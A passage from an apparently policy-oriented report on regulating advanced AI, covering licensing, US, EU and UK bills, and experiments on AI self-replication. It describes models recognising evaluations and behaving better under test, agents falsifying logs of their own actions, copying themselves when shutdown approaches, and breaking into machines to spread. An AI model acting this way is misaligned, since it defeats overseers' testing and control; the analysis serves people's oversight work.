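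Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability when it leaves such gaps. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants it to be central because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. He was replying to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who see it mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, finds liability more attractive when firms understand their risks better than an agency could, and safety regulation more attractive when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers generally do understand their risks better than an agency could, but in the largest AI disasters they could not pay for the harm and would probably escape a lawsuit, and only a rule that applies before the harm can prevent such disasters.

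## What can licensing before deployment keep out, and what does it miss?

A deployment licence applies before any harm occurs. An unsafe system that fails the examination never goes on sale, so no victim has to find a defendant who can pay damages. But "licensing" can mean several different arrangements, and most of them would let the system onto the market while the government was still deciding.

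Under *registration*, a developer tells an agency who it is and what it is building. Under a *compulsory audit*, an outside examiner checks the developer's work and reports on it. A *power to stop a release* allows an official or a judge to block or withdraw a system that appears dangerous. Under a *true licence*, the developer has to wait for approval before release. Only a true licence keeps a system off the market if the agency does nothing, which is the easiest way to tell it from the other three.

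An agency that is short of staff will often do nothing. If its only power is to stop a release, it must notice the danger, collect evidence and act before the copies spread. When the developer needs a licence before release, the developer must supply the evidence, and delay costs it money. Licensing therefore protects the public better when the agency is slow, but it also holds back safe systems.

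### The comparison with aircraft

Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI the way the United States regulates aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves the design of a new aircraft before it enters service, approves later changes, and updates its rules as it learns from experience. Hendrycks links this system to a 95 per cent fall in deaths on American commercial flights over 20 years.

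Licensing suits AI better than it suits aircraft in one respect. After the FAA approves a design, it still has to make sure that the factory builds each aircraft to that design. Copies of an AI model are exact, so examiners who have tested one copy have tested them all. A single decision can govern millions of copies, so one mistaken approval can let millions through.

The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. American officials have certified aircraft designs since the 1920s, so certification alone cannot explain a fall in deaths that came many decades later. Accident investigators and airlines that share data on near misses probably deserve much of the credit. An AI regulator would start with few such records. Hendrycks notes that aviation rules "are written in blood" and wants AI rules in place before people die. That is reasonable, but examiners who write a test before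 any accident have to guess which faults to look for.

Aircraft are also easier to test than AI agents. A wing bends the same way under a given load whether or not an engineer is measuring it. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the messages it receives, and customers change all of these after approval. The FAA can insist on approving changes to aircraft because manufacturers make them slowly, but a vendor may rewrite its agent's instructions every week. If every change needed approval, the regulator would receive more applications than it could review. If few did, the system in use could soon differ greatly from the one that was approved.

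### How much one examination achieves

Suppose developers apply for licences for 100 systems, of which 10 are unsafe. The licensing test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the safe ones. Two unsafe systems and 81 safe ones pass, so the unsafe share falls from 10 per cent of applications to 2.4 per cent of licensed systems. Nine of the 17 rejected systems are safe.

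The systems that pass then compete. Suppose the unsafe ones spread 1.2 times as fast as the safe ones in each period, perhaps because they skip checks that slow the others down. If S safe systems and U unsafe ones start out with equal numbers of copies, and g is the ratio of their growth, the unsafe copies equal the safe ones after

n = ln(S/U) / ln(g)

periods. With 81 safe systems, 2 unsafe ones and a ratio of 1.2, that takes about 20 periods. Without any test, 10 unsafe systems would catch up with 90 safe ones in about 12. The examination therefore delays the outcome by eight periods, or four years if a period lasts six months. A better test, which caught 95 per cent of unsafe systems, would delay it by about 16 periods. Neither test changes which systems grow faster once they are on the market.

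The obvious remedy is to test every system again in each period. Suppose the test's errors are independent, so an unsafe system that passed last time still has an 80 per cent chance of failing this time. The number of unsafe copies relative to safe ones then changes each period by a factor of

1.2 × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.27

and the unsafe systems soon disappear. Even a poor test would do. If it caught just over a quarter of unsafe systems each time, it would outweigh their faster growth. But repeated testing would also remove a tenth of the safe systems in every round. After ten rounds, only 35 per cent of the safe systems would still have a licence, unless developers could appeal.

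In practice, a test's errors are rarely independent. If examiners put the same questions to the same model, they will usually get similar results. The two unsafe systems that passed the first test may have a fault that the test doesn't cover. They would then pass every time and catch up with the safe systems after 20 periods, as before. If one of them had passed by luck and failed the next test, the other would still catch up after about 24 periods. Retesting therefore works to the extent that each new test covers faults the last one didn't. Aviation regulators learn what else to test for from accident investigations, and AI regulators would need to learn it from incident reports and from observing systems in use.

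### The law so far

Europe has a power to stop releases, while the newest American state laws rely on registration and audit.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without the European Commission's approval, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. Once a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

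Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, bars such a developer from developing, deploying or operating one of these models in the state from 2027 unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Because the condition is a filing and a fee, this is a form of registration, though it resembles a licence.

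The yearly audits start in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote. The framework describes how the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and when it has changed a model enough to require a new public report. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass its audit by following that framework.

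Fines in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. This penalty on growth is far too small to outweigh a commercial advantage like those in the earlier examples, though the publicity might cost a company more than the fine.

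New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers developers of the same size. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires them to publish a safety framework, report on each new model no later than its release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and help pay for administration, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. New York does not require a yearly audit.

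Two California bills from 2025 proposed oversight of AI without requiring developers to get permission before a release. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified systems could have used it as a defence if someone sued over an injury. In the screening example, that defence would protect the makers of the two unsafe systems that passed, and their victims would lose a claim that might have slowed the spread of those systems. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

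The federal government has no licensing law, but it has already used export controls to stop a release. Anthropic had to suspend access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export controls can keep a model off the market, but Congress wrote them to govern trade, and they don't give developers a safety test to pass or a deadline for a decision.

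### Proposals in Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to a true licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also means that when the NSA has more models than it can examine in time, developers could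 release some before their reviews are finished.

The bill would replace a voluntary system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to arrange for developers to share models with the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department would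 then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

A judge is a useful safeguard against an agency that acts for political reasons. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because few judges would apply it to a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, even if the disaster would cost trillions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft and notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale the bill specifies.

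The rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order without first going to court. The order could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte.

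Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would apply after release. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million the previous year. Read literally, this would leave out a new system during its first year on sale, which may be when people know least about it. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped it would pass before the new Congress began in January.

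The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit systems that surpass human abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. Taken literally, this could prevent a company from retraining a model to correct a fault. After the pause, the department would review new models, a process that could amount to a true licence. According to MeriTalk, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved. Both versions of the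 bill went to committees in September.

Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026. Any that it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### A British ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq (2026), the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the responsible human authorities. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting "precursors", meaning resources that developers could use to build such a system.

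The definition is based on what a system can do to the people in charge, which is more relevant to safety than its score on intelligence tests. But a developer cannot easily prove that a system lacks this ability, and an examiner may discover it only when control fails. The restrictions on precursors are meant to address this by applying earlier.

The bill is unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. The government has rejected a milder proposal in the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres, saying that the country cannot "simply turn AI off". That decision concerned a separate bill, but it suggests that the government is unlikely to support a ban.

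### Models that recognise the test

Licensing relies on a system behaving the same way in the examination as it will afterwards. Hendrycks warns that an agent could act differently once developers release it, and there is some evidence that models could do this. In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, though less accurately than people. A model must be able to recognise a test before it can behave better because of it, though recognising a test doesn't mean it will.

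This can undermine a licence even if no model plans to deceive anyone. If developers train many versions and submit only those that pass, they will favour versions that behave well under test conditions, including any that behave well only under those conditions. Suppose this halves the share of unsafe systems that the test catches in the screening example, from 80 to 40 per cent. Six unsafe systems then pass alongside 81 safe ones, and the unsafe systems match the safe ones in number after about 14 periods, only two periods later than with no test.

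Car regulators had this problem with Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The cars had government approval, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

Examiners of AI could do something similar by sampling an agent's real work after release, while protecting customers' privacy. They could also replay real tasks in the examination to make it harder to recognise. Hendrycks suggests inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of deception, though he accepts that these may be too complex for people to understand. None of these methods is certain to succeed, but each makes different errors from a standard test. Retesting is worthwhile because a system that fools the examination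 may still fail one of these other checks.

### Who influences the rules

Companies have a strong interest in shaping the test they must pass. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Anthropic also tried to influence the rules that would govern it, proposing a draft bill four months after the government stopped two of its models in June. Had the draft been law then, officials would probably have had to convince a judge before stopping them.

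Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they examine. The FAA, which Hendrycks uses as his model, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Boeing withheld important information about a flight-control system from the FAA, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face more pressure to delegate because developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models.

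Independent auditors and published reports reduce this danger, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor in both Illinois and Anthropic's draft. Even if a rule forbids payment for a favourable result, the auditor has an incentive to give one so that it is hired again. An agency could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself and billing developers.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies may treat an official standard as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. He is discussing the kill-switch bill, but the argument applies even more to a licence, which shows customers that a system has passed. Courts can preserve the incentive to exceed the standard by holding a licensed developer liable for overlooking a danger it should have found.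 Lawmakers would weaken that incentive if they made a licence a complete defence, as SB 813 would have done with its certificate.

### Who has to comply

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an examination cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Large companies could then welcome licensing because it kept competitors out. *Reason* blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

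Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting small companies. New York's rules do not apply to businesses that only use other companies' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would vary developers' duties by size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baker Botts reports that the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

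These exemptions answer the complaint about cost, but they also cover many companies too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, so neither a licence nor the threat of damages would fully restrain them. The vendor of the rule-bending telephone agent would also be exempt if it had built its product on someone else's model, even though the fault lies in how the vendor trained the agent. Lawmakers could exempt small companies from the full examination except when the use is dangerous. Public money could pay for tests that a small applicant could not afford.

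### Models that stay inside the company

A deployment licence has no effect until a developer wants to deploy. Illinois and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only for its own work has not deployed it. The Hugging Face intrusion came from the stage before deployment, since the research model involved was not on sale. The rules differ considerably in how far they cover this stage.

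| Law or proposal | Who could stop a model | Treatment of models used only by their developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Mostly outside the rules until the model reaches the market |
| Illinois SB 315 | No official has to approve a release | The safety framework must address internal use, and the developer sends the state risk summaries, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | No official has to approve a release | As in Illinois, but without the yearly audit |
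| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its review | Review comes before release or deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Would cover a model's "release or use", according to press reports |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce secretary | Emergency orders can stop internal use and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | Covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing |
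| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | The pause would cover training as well as release |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | A ban set by Parliament | The ban would cover development and operation |

Internal use matters for selection as well as for accidents. A developer can use an unreleased model to help design its successor or to write training material for it. The successor may then pass an examination and reach the market even though no examiner saw the model that shaped it. If the unreleased model had a habit that the test doesn't detect, every later model descended from it could inherit that habit. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

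The main argument against requiring a licence for internal use is that developers cannot know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. If the licence required a safety test first, they could never begin testing. A strict rule might also prevent researchers from studying dangerous behaviour to correct it.

Aviation has a solution to this problem, which Hendrycks does not mention. A manufacturer cannot certify a design without flying it, so the FAA issues experimental certificates for prototypes and limits where and how they may fly, because a crash can harm bystanders. An AI regulator could likewise allow early tests only on isolated machines, then permit internet access or wider use inside the company as the model passed each stage. At first, examiners would check how well the test environment contains the model, which is easier than inspecting a new model's behaviour.

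Such a system would need inspectors who could visit while tests were running. The state laws instead rely on what developers report. A summary every three months could help officials notice a company taking greater risks over time, but it could come too late to help stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

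## Can copying by AI systems be limited?

Most copying of AI systems is ordinary business. When more customers call, a telephone company runs more copies of its AI agent. A limit on copying has to leave most of this alone and still stop the copies that nobody approved. Which rules can do this depends on who decided to make the copy.

### Who decides to make a copy

Liability, licence conditions and rules on computing power are all easy to apply to a company that starts more instances of an AI system. Software may start the instances automatically when demand rises, but an employee chose that setting and the company pays the bill.

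Agents can also start other agents. *Evolutionary AI Control* describes a coding agent whose deployer lets it copy itself to work on a large task in parallel. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes, and can revise them. Nobody approves the individual copies, and the deployer may not know how many there are.

Self-replication can also happen without permission from anyone with authority over the system or the machine.

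| Kind of copying | Example | Who decides | Rules that can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company starts more instances | The telephone company doubles its agents before a sale | The company | Liability, licence conditions, compute rules |
| An agent starts authorised sub-agents | A coding agent starts 50 helpers | The agent, within limits the deployer set | Caps on numbers and spending, registration, the deployer's liability |
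| A system copies itself without permission | An agent installs itself on a stranger's server | Nobody with authority to decide | Bans on releasing such systems, device security, removal by whoever runs the machine or network |

Authorised copying can turn into self-replication. In the coding example, a small fraction of the permitted copies start new copies outside the permitted environment. A deployer that limits sub-agents therefore also reduces the opportunities for unauthorised copying.

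A rule also has to define a copy. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires a complete, working replica, including the model's weights (its trained parameters), its application code and the software it needs to run. That definition leaves out some agents that could spread more easily. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, is defined by a few text files and relies on a language model that may run elsewhere. Such an agent can spread by copying only those files, so a ban on copying weights would not apply to it. However, it depends more on outside services, and a company that supplies the model could cut it off.

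### What the experiments have found

In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. According to BGR, they ran ten trials, and the models produced separate, working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of cases respectively. In one scenario, the model was to copy itself when it detected an approaching shutdown, and in another, each copy was to make a further copy. The models were following instructions and had tools for operating the computer, so the study showed that they could copy themselves on request. This is less surprising than it sounds, because copying files and starting a program are routine server tasks.

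Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four parts for their 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's control, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copy running for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models succeeded at many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later found that success rates on such tests in controlled settings had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

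Success rates on separate tasks overstate a model's chance of completing all of them in a row. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages, and the chances were independent, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic makes later progress look sudden, because raising the chance at each stage to 90 per cent would raise the overall success rate to 66 per cent.

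Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 2025 and sorted them into three zones. Green allows routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. On self-replication, most models were green, some reasoning models were yellow and none was red. For the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 13 newer models and added a scenario with scarce resources and a persistent threat of termination. The added scenario brings the test closer to the practical worry about how a system behaves under pressure, as well as whether it can copy itself when asked.

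Another experiment required agents to break into other machines before copying themselves. Live in the Future, a little-known website, reports that the research group Palisade measured success rates rising from 6 to 81 per cent. The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them targets with known weaknesses and suitable hardware, and let them act without a person reviewing each command. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks the best models are currently too large for self-replication to be feasible. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would also attract attention.

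Small models would avoid part of that difficulty, and Anthropic examined them in October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate, simplified test of the whole process, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread an installation to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

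However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the model has 744 billion parameters, far too many for the simulated devices, so it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on them. Models small enough for such devices could not complete the sequence reliably. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies malicious software at Georgia Tech, calls the break-in trivial. He also objects to the word "self-replicating" because Zhou and Freeman's design splits a model across several devices instead of putting a complete copy on each.

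Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. The difference matters little for a legislature, which would probably need longer than that to pass a law. It is still unclear whether success in the simplified test would carry over to defended machines, and how far a self-copying system would spread before people removed it.

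### The arithmetic of containment

Epidemiologists describe an infection by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case causes. For AI systems, R is the average number of unauthorised successors each unauthorised copy leaves before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, each generation of a lineage is on average smaller than the last, and the lineage eventually dies out.

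That doesn't bring the number of copies to zero if new ones keep escaping. Suppose I new copies appear in each generation, through accidents, theft or deliberate release. If there are N copies now, the next generation has RN + I. The number stops changing when N = RN + I, which gives

N = I/(1 − R)

With 10 new copies per generation and an R of 0.8, the population settles at 50. Each lineage dies out, but others replace it.

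| R | Copies with 10 releases per generation | Copies with 5 releases per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | Grows by 10 each generation | Grows by 5 each generation |
| 1.2 | Grows by more than 20 per cent each generation | Grows by more than 20 per cent each generation |

When R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is below 1, halving the number of releases halves the population. Small changes in R matter most when it is close to 1. If R is 1 or higher, the population keeps growing until the copies run out of machines. Rules therefore have to reduce both releases and the survival of copies.

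Reducing the number of releases still helps when R is above 1, because a lineage that starts with one copy can die out by chance. If R is 1.2 and the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, the lineage of a single escaped copy has about a 69 per cent chance of dying out. With ten separate escapes, the chance that all ten lineages die out is only about 2 per cent.

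The formula for N assumes a steady inflow, which may be optimistic. *Evolutionary AI Control* proves that unauthorised copies can increase without limit, even though each leaves fewer than one successor, if a growing authorised population keeps producing them. In the example with an R of 0.8, if the 10 releases per generation rise by 10 per cent each generation because companies run more agents, the unauthorised population also grows by 10 per cent per generation and doubles about every seven generations. A company that keeps its rate of escapes per agent fixed will therefore have more escapes each year as it runs more agents.

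An average R can also hide a dangerous variant. Suppose 990 of 1,000 unauthorised copies have an R of 0.8, and the other 10 are better at avoiding removal and have an R of 1.05. Over 22 generations the population falls to about 37, which looks like a successful clean-up, but most of the remaining copies belong to the second group and the total then starts to rise. Authorities would need to examine the copies that escape removal as well as count them.

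Two lineages that would each die out alone can also grow together if each raises the other's R above 1. For example, one may be good at finding weak machines and the other at staying hidden. Alternating between two rules can also fail even when either rule alone would work. In an idealized case, copies on cloud servers can spread only to home devices, and copies on home devices only to cloud servers. Blocking copying from either type of machine ends the population after two generations. But if officials switch between the two rules at the wrong moments, the copies are always on the type of machine that isn't blocked, and with two successors each, they double every generation. These examples come from *Evolutionary AI Control*, a new preprint, and are deliberately extreme, but they give a good reason to test restrictions together and apply them to all types of machine at once.

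Conventional malicious software can infect a new machine in seconds, but Anthropic estimates that a 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on the cheap television boxes in the study, according to Tom's Hardware. If a copy produces one successor every two days, R stays below 1 as long as copies survive for less than two days on average. Defenders might therefore have time to stop such a model even if they would be too slow to stop an ordinary worm.

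Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by a single agent. The elapsed time could be much shorter because the copies would work at the same time. Going from one copy to two million takes 21 doublings, which at 28 to 51 hours each would take between three and a half and six and a half weeks. This assumes that every device could run a copy alone and that nobody removed any. In Anthropic's experiment, a 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 boxes to run at all, so real growth would be much slower. Anthropic also estimates that two million devices would provide only about as much computing power for running models as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

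### Central control and red lines

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the strictest proposal, which is central human control over AI reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control would have to be "absolute and complete". Any gap in it would favour variants like the one with a reproduction number (R) of 1.05.

The recommendation describes an outcome more than a way to reach it. No government controls every computer, and requiring a central authority to approve every instance that companies start each day would stop ordinary business. Imperfect control is also worth having, since it can keep the population small as long as no variant has an R above 1. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, appeal to the precautionary principle as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against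 serious or irreversible damage. That principle supports early action against self-replication, but it doesn't by itself support absolute control, whose costs nobody has estimated.

Two international statements, neither binding on governments, have called for limits on AI systems copying themselves. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. This rule also covered building new systems of similar or greater ability, so that a system could not avoid it by making a slightly different successor. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026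 and gave autonomous self-replication as an example of what to limit.

The Beijing wording prohibits an ability. Under a literal reading, the two models in the Fudan study violated it before the researchers tested them, and anyone could already download both. A rule about acts would be easier to apply. It could forbid people from releasing a system to spread unsupervised and require developers to prevent their systems from doing so. Rana and Singh's proposed ban on unsupervised self-deployment is one example. But such a rule applies only after someone has released a system or failed to contain one. A regulator that wants to prevent the first escape also needs a rule about ability, with a test and a pass mark.

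Existing law contains neither prohibition. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists self-replication among the risks from powerful general-purpose models, which gives developers reason to consider it when they assess their models, but the Act does not ban it. Hacking laws cover some break-ins, though they raise the same difficulties over intent that arose after the Hugging Face intrusion. They don't cover an agent that rents a server with its own money and installs a copy there.

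### Registering each copy

Registration would make every agent traceable to somebody. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", in which each AI system is listed on an independent register and linked to at least one legal person, such as a company. Software checks the agent's actions against the legal terms attached to it, and its authority can be revoked. Their definition of an agent includes agents created by other agents, even copies of their creator, so if an agent started 50 helpers, somebody would be responsible for each one.

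Registration would suit authorised sub-agents well. A bank could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, just as a car park can refuse a car without number plates. After an incident, investigators could find the responsible company without the months of comparing coding styles that researchers went through after the RubyGems attack.

Registration would do less to limit self-replication, because a system that copies itself without permission won't register the copy. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. Registration would still reduce R if enough websites, banks and cloud companies turned away unregistered agents, since an agent needs some of them to obtain money or machines. It would protect poorly against an agent that steals a registered agent's credentials or spreads through poorly secured household devices, which don't check registration.

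### Caps on numbers and spending

Deployers can also limit how many agents run under their authority. The design of the cap matters because sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. If each agent may start five others, the limit seems strict. But with four levels below the first agent, the total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

With six levels it is 19,531. A cap per agent therefore doesn't cap the population unless the deployer also limits the number of levels.

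A shared budget works better. If a task has a budget of $100 and running an agent costs $2 an hour, its agents get 50 hours in total, however many there are. Each new agent's allowance comes out of its parent's, so copying divides the budget without increasing it. This only works if the agents cannot tamper with the software that tracks the budget. The July investigators found agents falsifying logs of their own actions, so a deployer should not rely on agents to report how many helpers they have started.

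How far a deployer can enforce such caps depends on where its agents work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can control the whole system. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own part. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Reid and colleagues count replicating agent populations among the failures that can arise when agents interact. A company can cap its own agents at 100, but the cap doesn't stop a supplier's agent from starting 1,000 when one of the company's agents sends it a request.

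Caps on the number of agents can slow work down, and running agents in parallel is often the reason for using them. Suppose a company wants to check 1,000 files that each take an agent ten minutes. One agent needs about a week, and 100 agents need an hour and 40 minutes. A cap of 20 would stretch the job to more than eight hours. If a person had to approve 1,000 agents individually, at one minute each, the approvals alone would take about 17 hours. Approving a total budget in advance takes far less time and still prevents uncontrolled growth, so it is the better rule for harmless tasks.

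A cap on copying would not have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI had started the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board for its own test. The agents did their damage by working together. Limits on the number of agents need to be combined with limits on what they can access.

### Thresholds in companies' safety policies

Some developers have used self-replication as a threshold in their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 placed autonomous replication among its research categories, which do not automatically trigger safeguards. Live in the Future reports that Anthropic dropped self-replication from its thresholds in its February 2026 version, and that by May neither company had a safety trigger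 for it.

A threshold of this kind has an advantage over most laws because it can take effect while a model is still inside the company. It can also take account of test results too new for legislation. But the developer chooses the test and the consequences, and can change both. If the account of Anthropic's policy is right, the company removed the threshold just as models were becoming much better at the task. It may have had a defensible reason, such as believing that other thresholds cover the same danger, but outsiders can't hold a company to a limit it has removed.

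A law could require a threshold without specifying the details. For example, it could make developers test for self-replication, publish the result, and keep any model that scores above a set level on isolated machines until an outside examiner has checked its safeguards. The law would not reach developers outside its scope or models that developers no longer control.

### Models that anyone may copy

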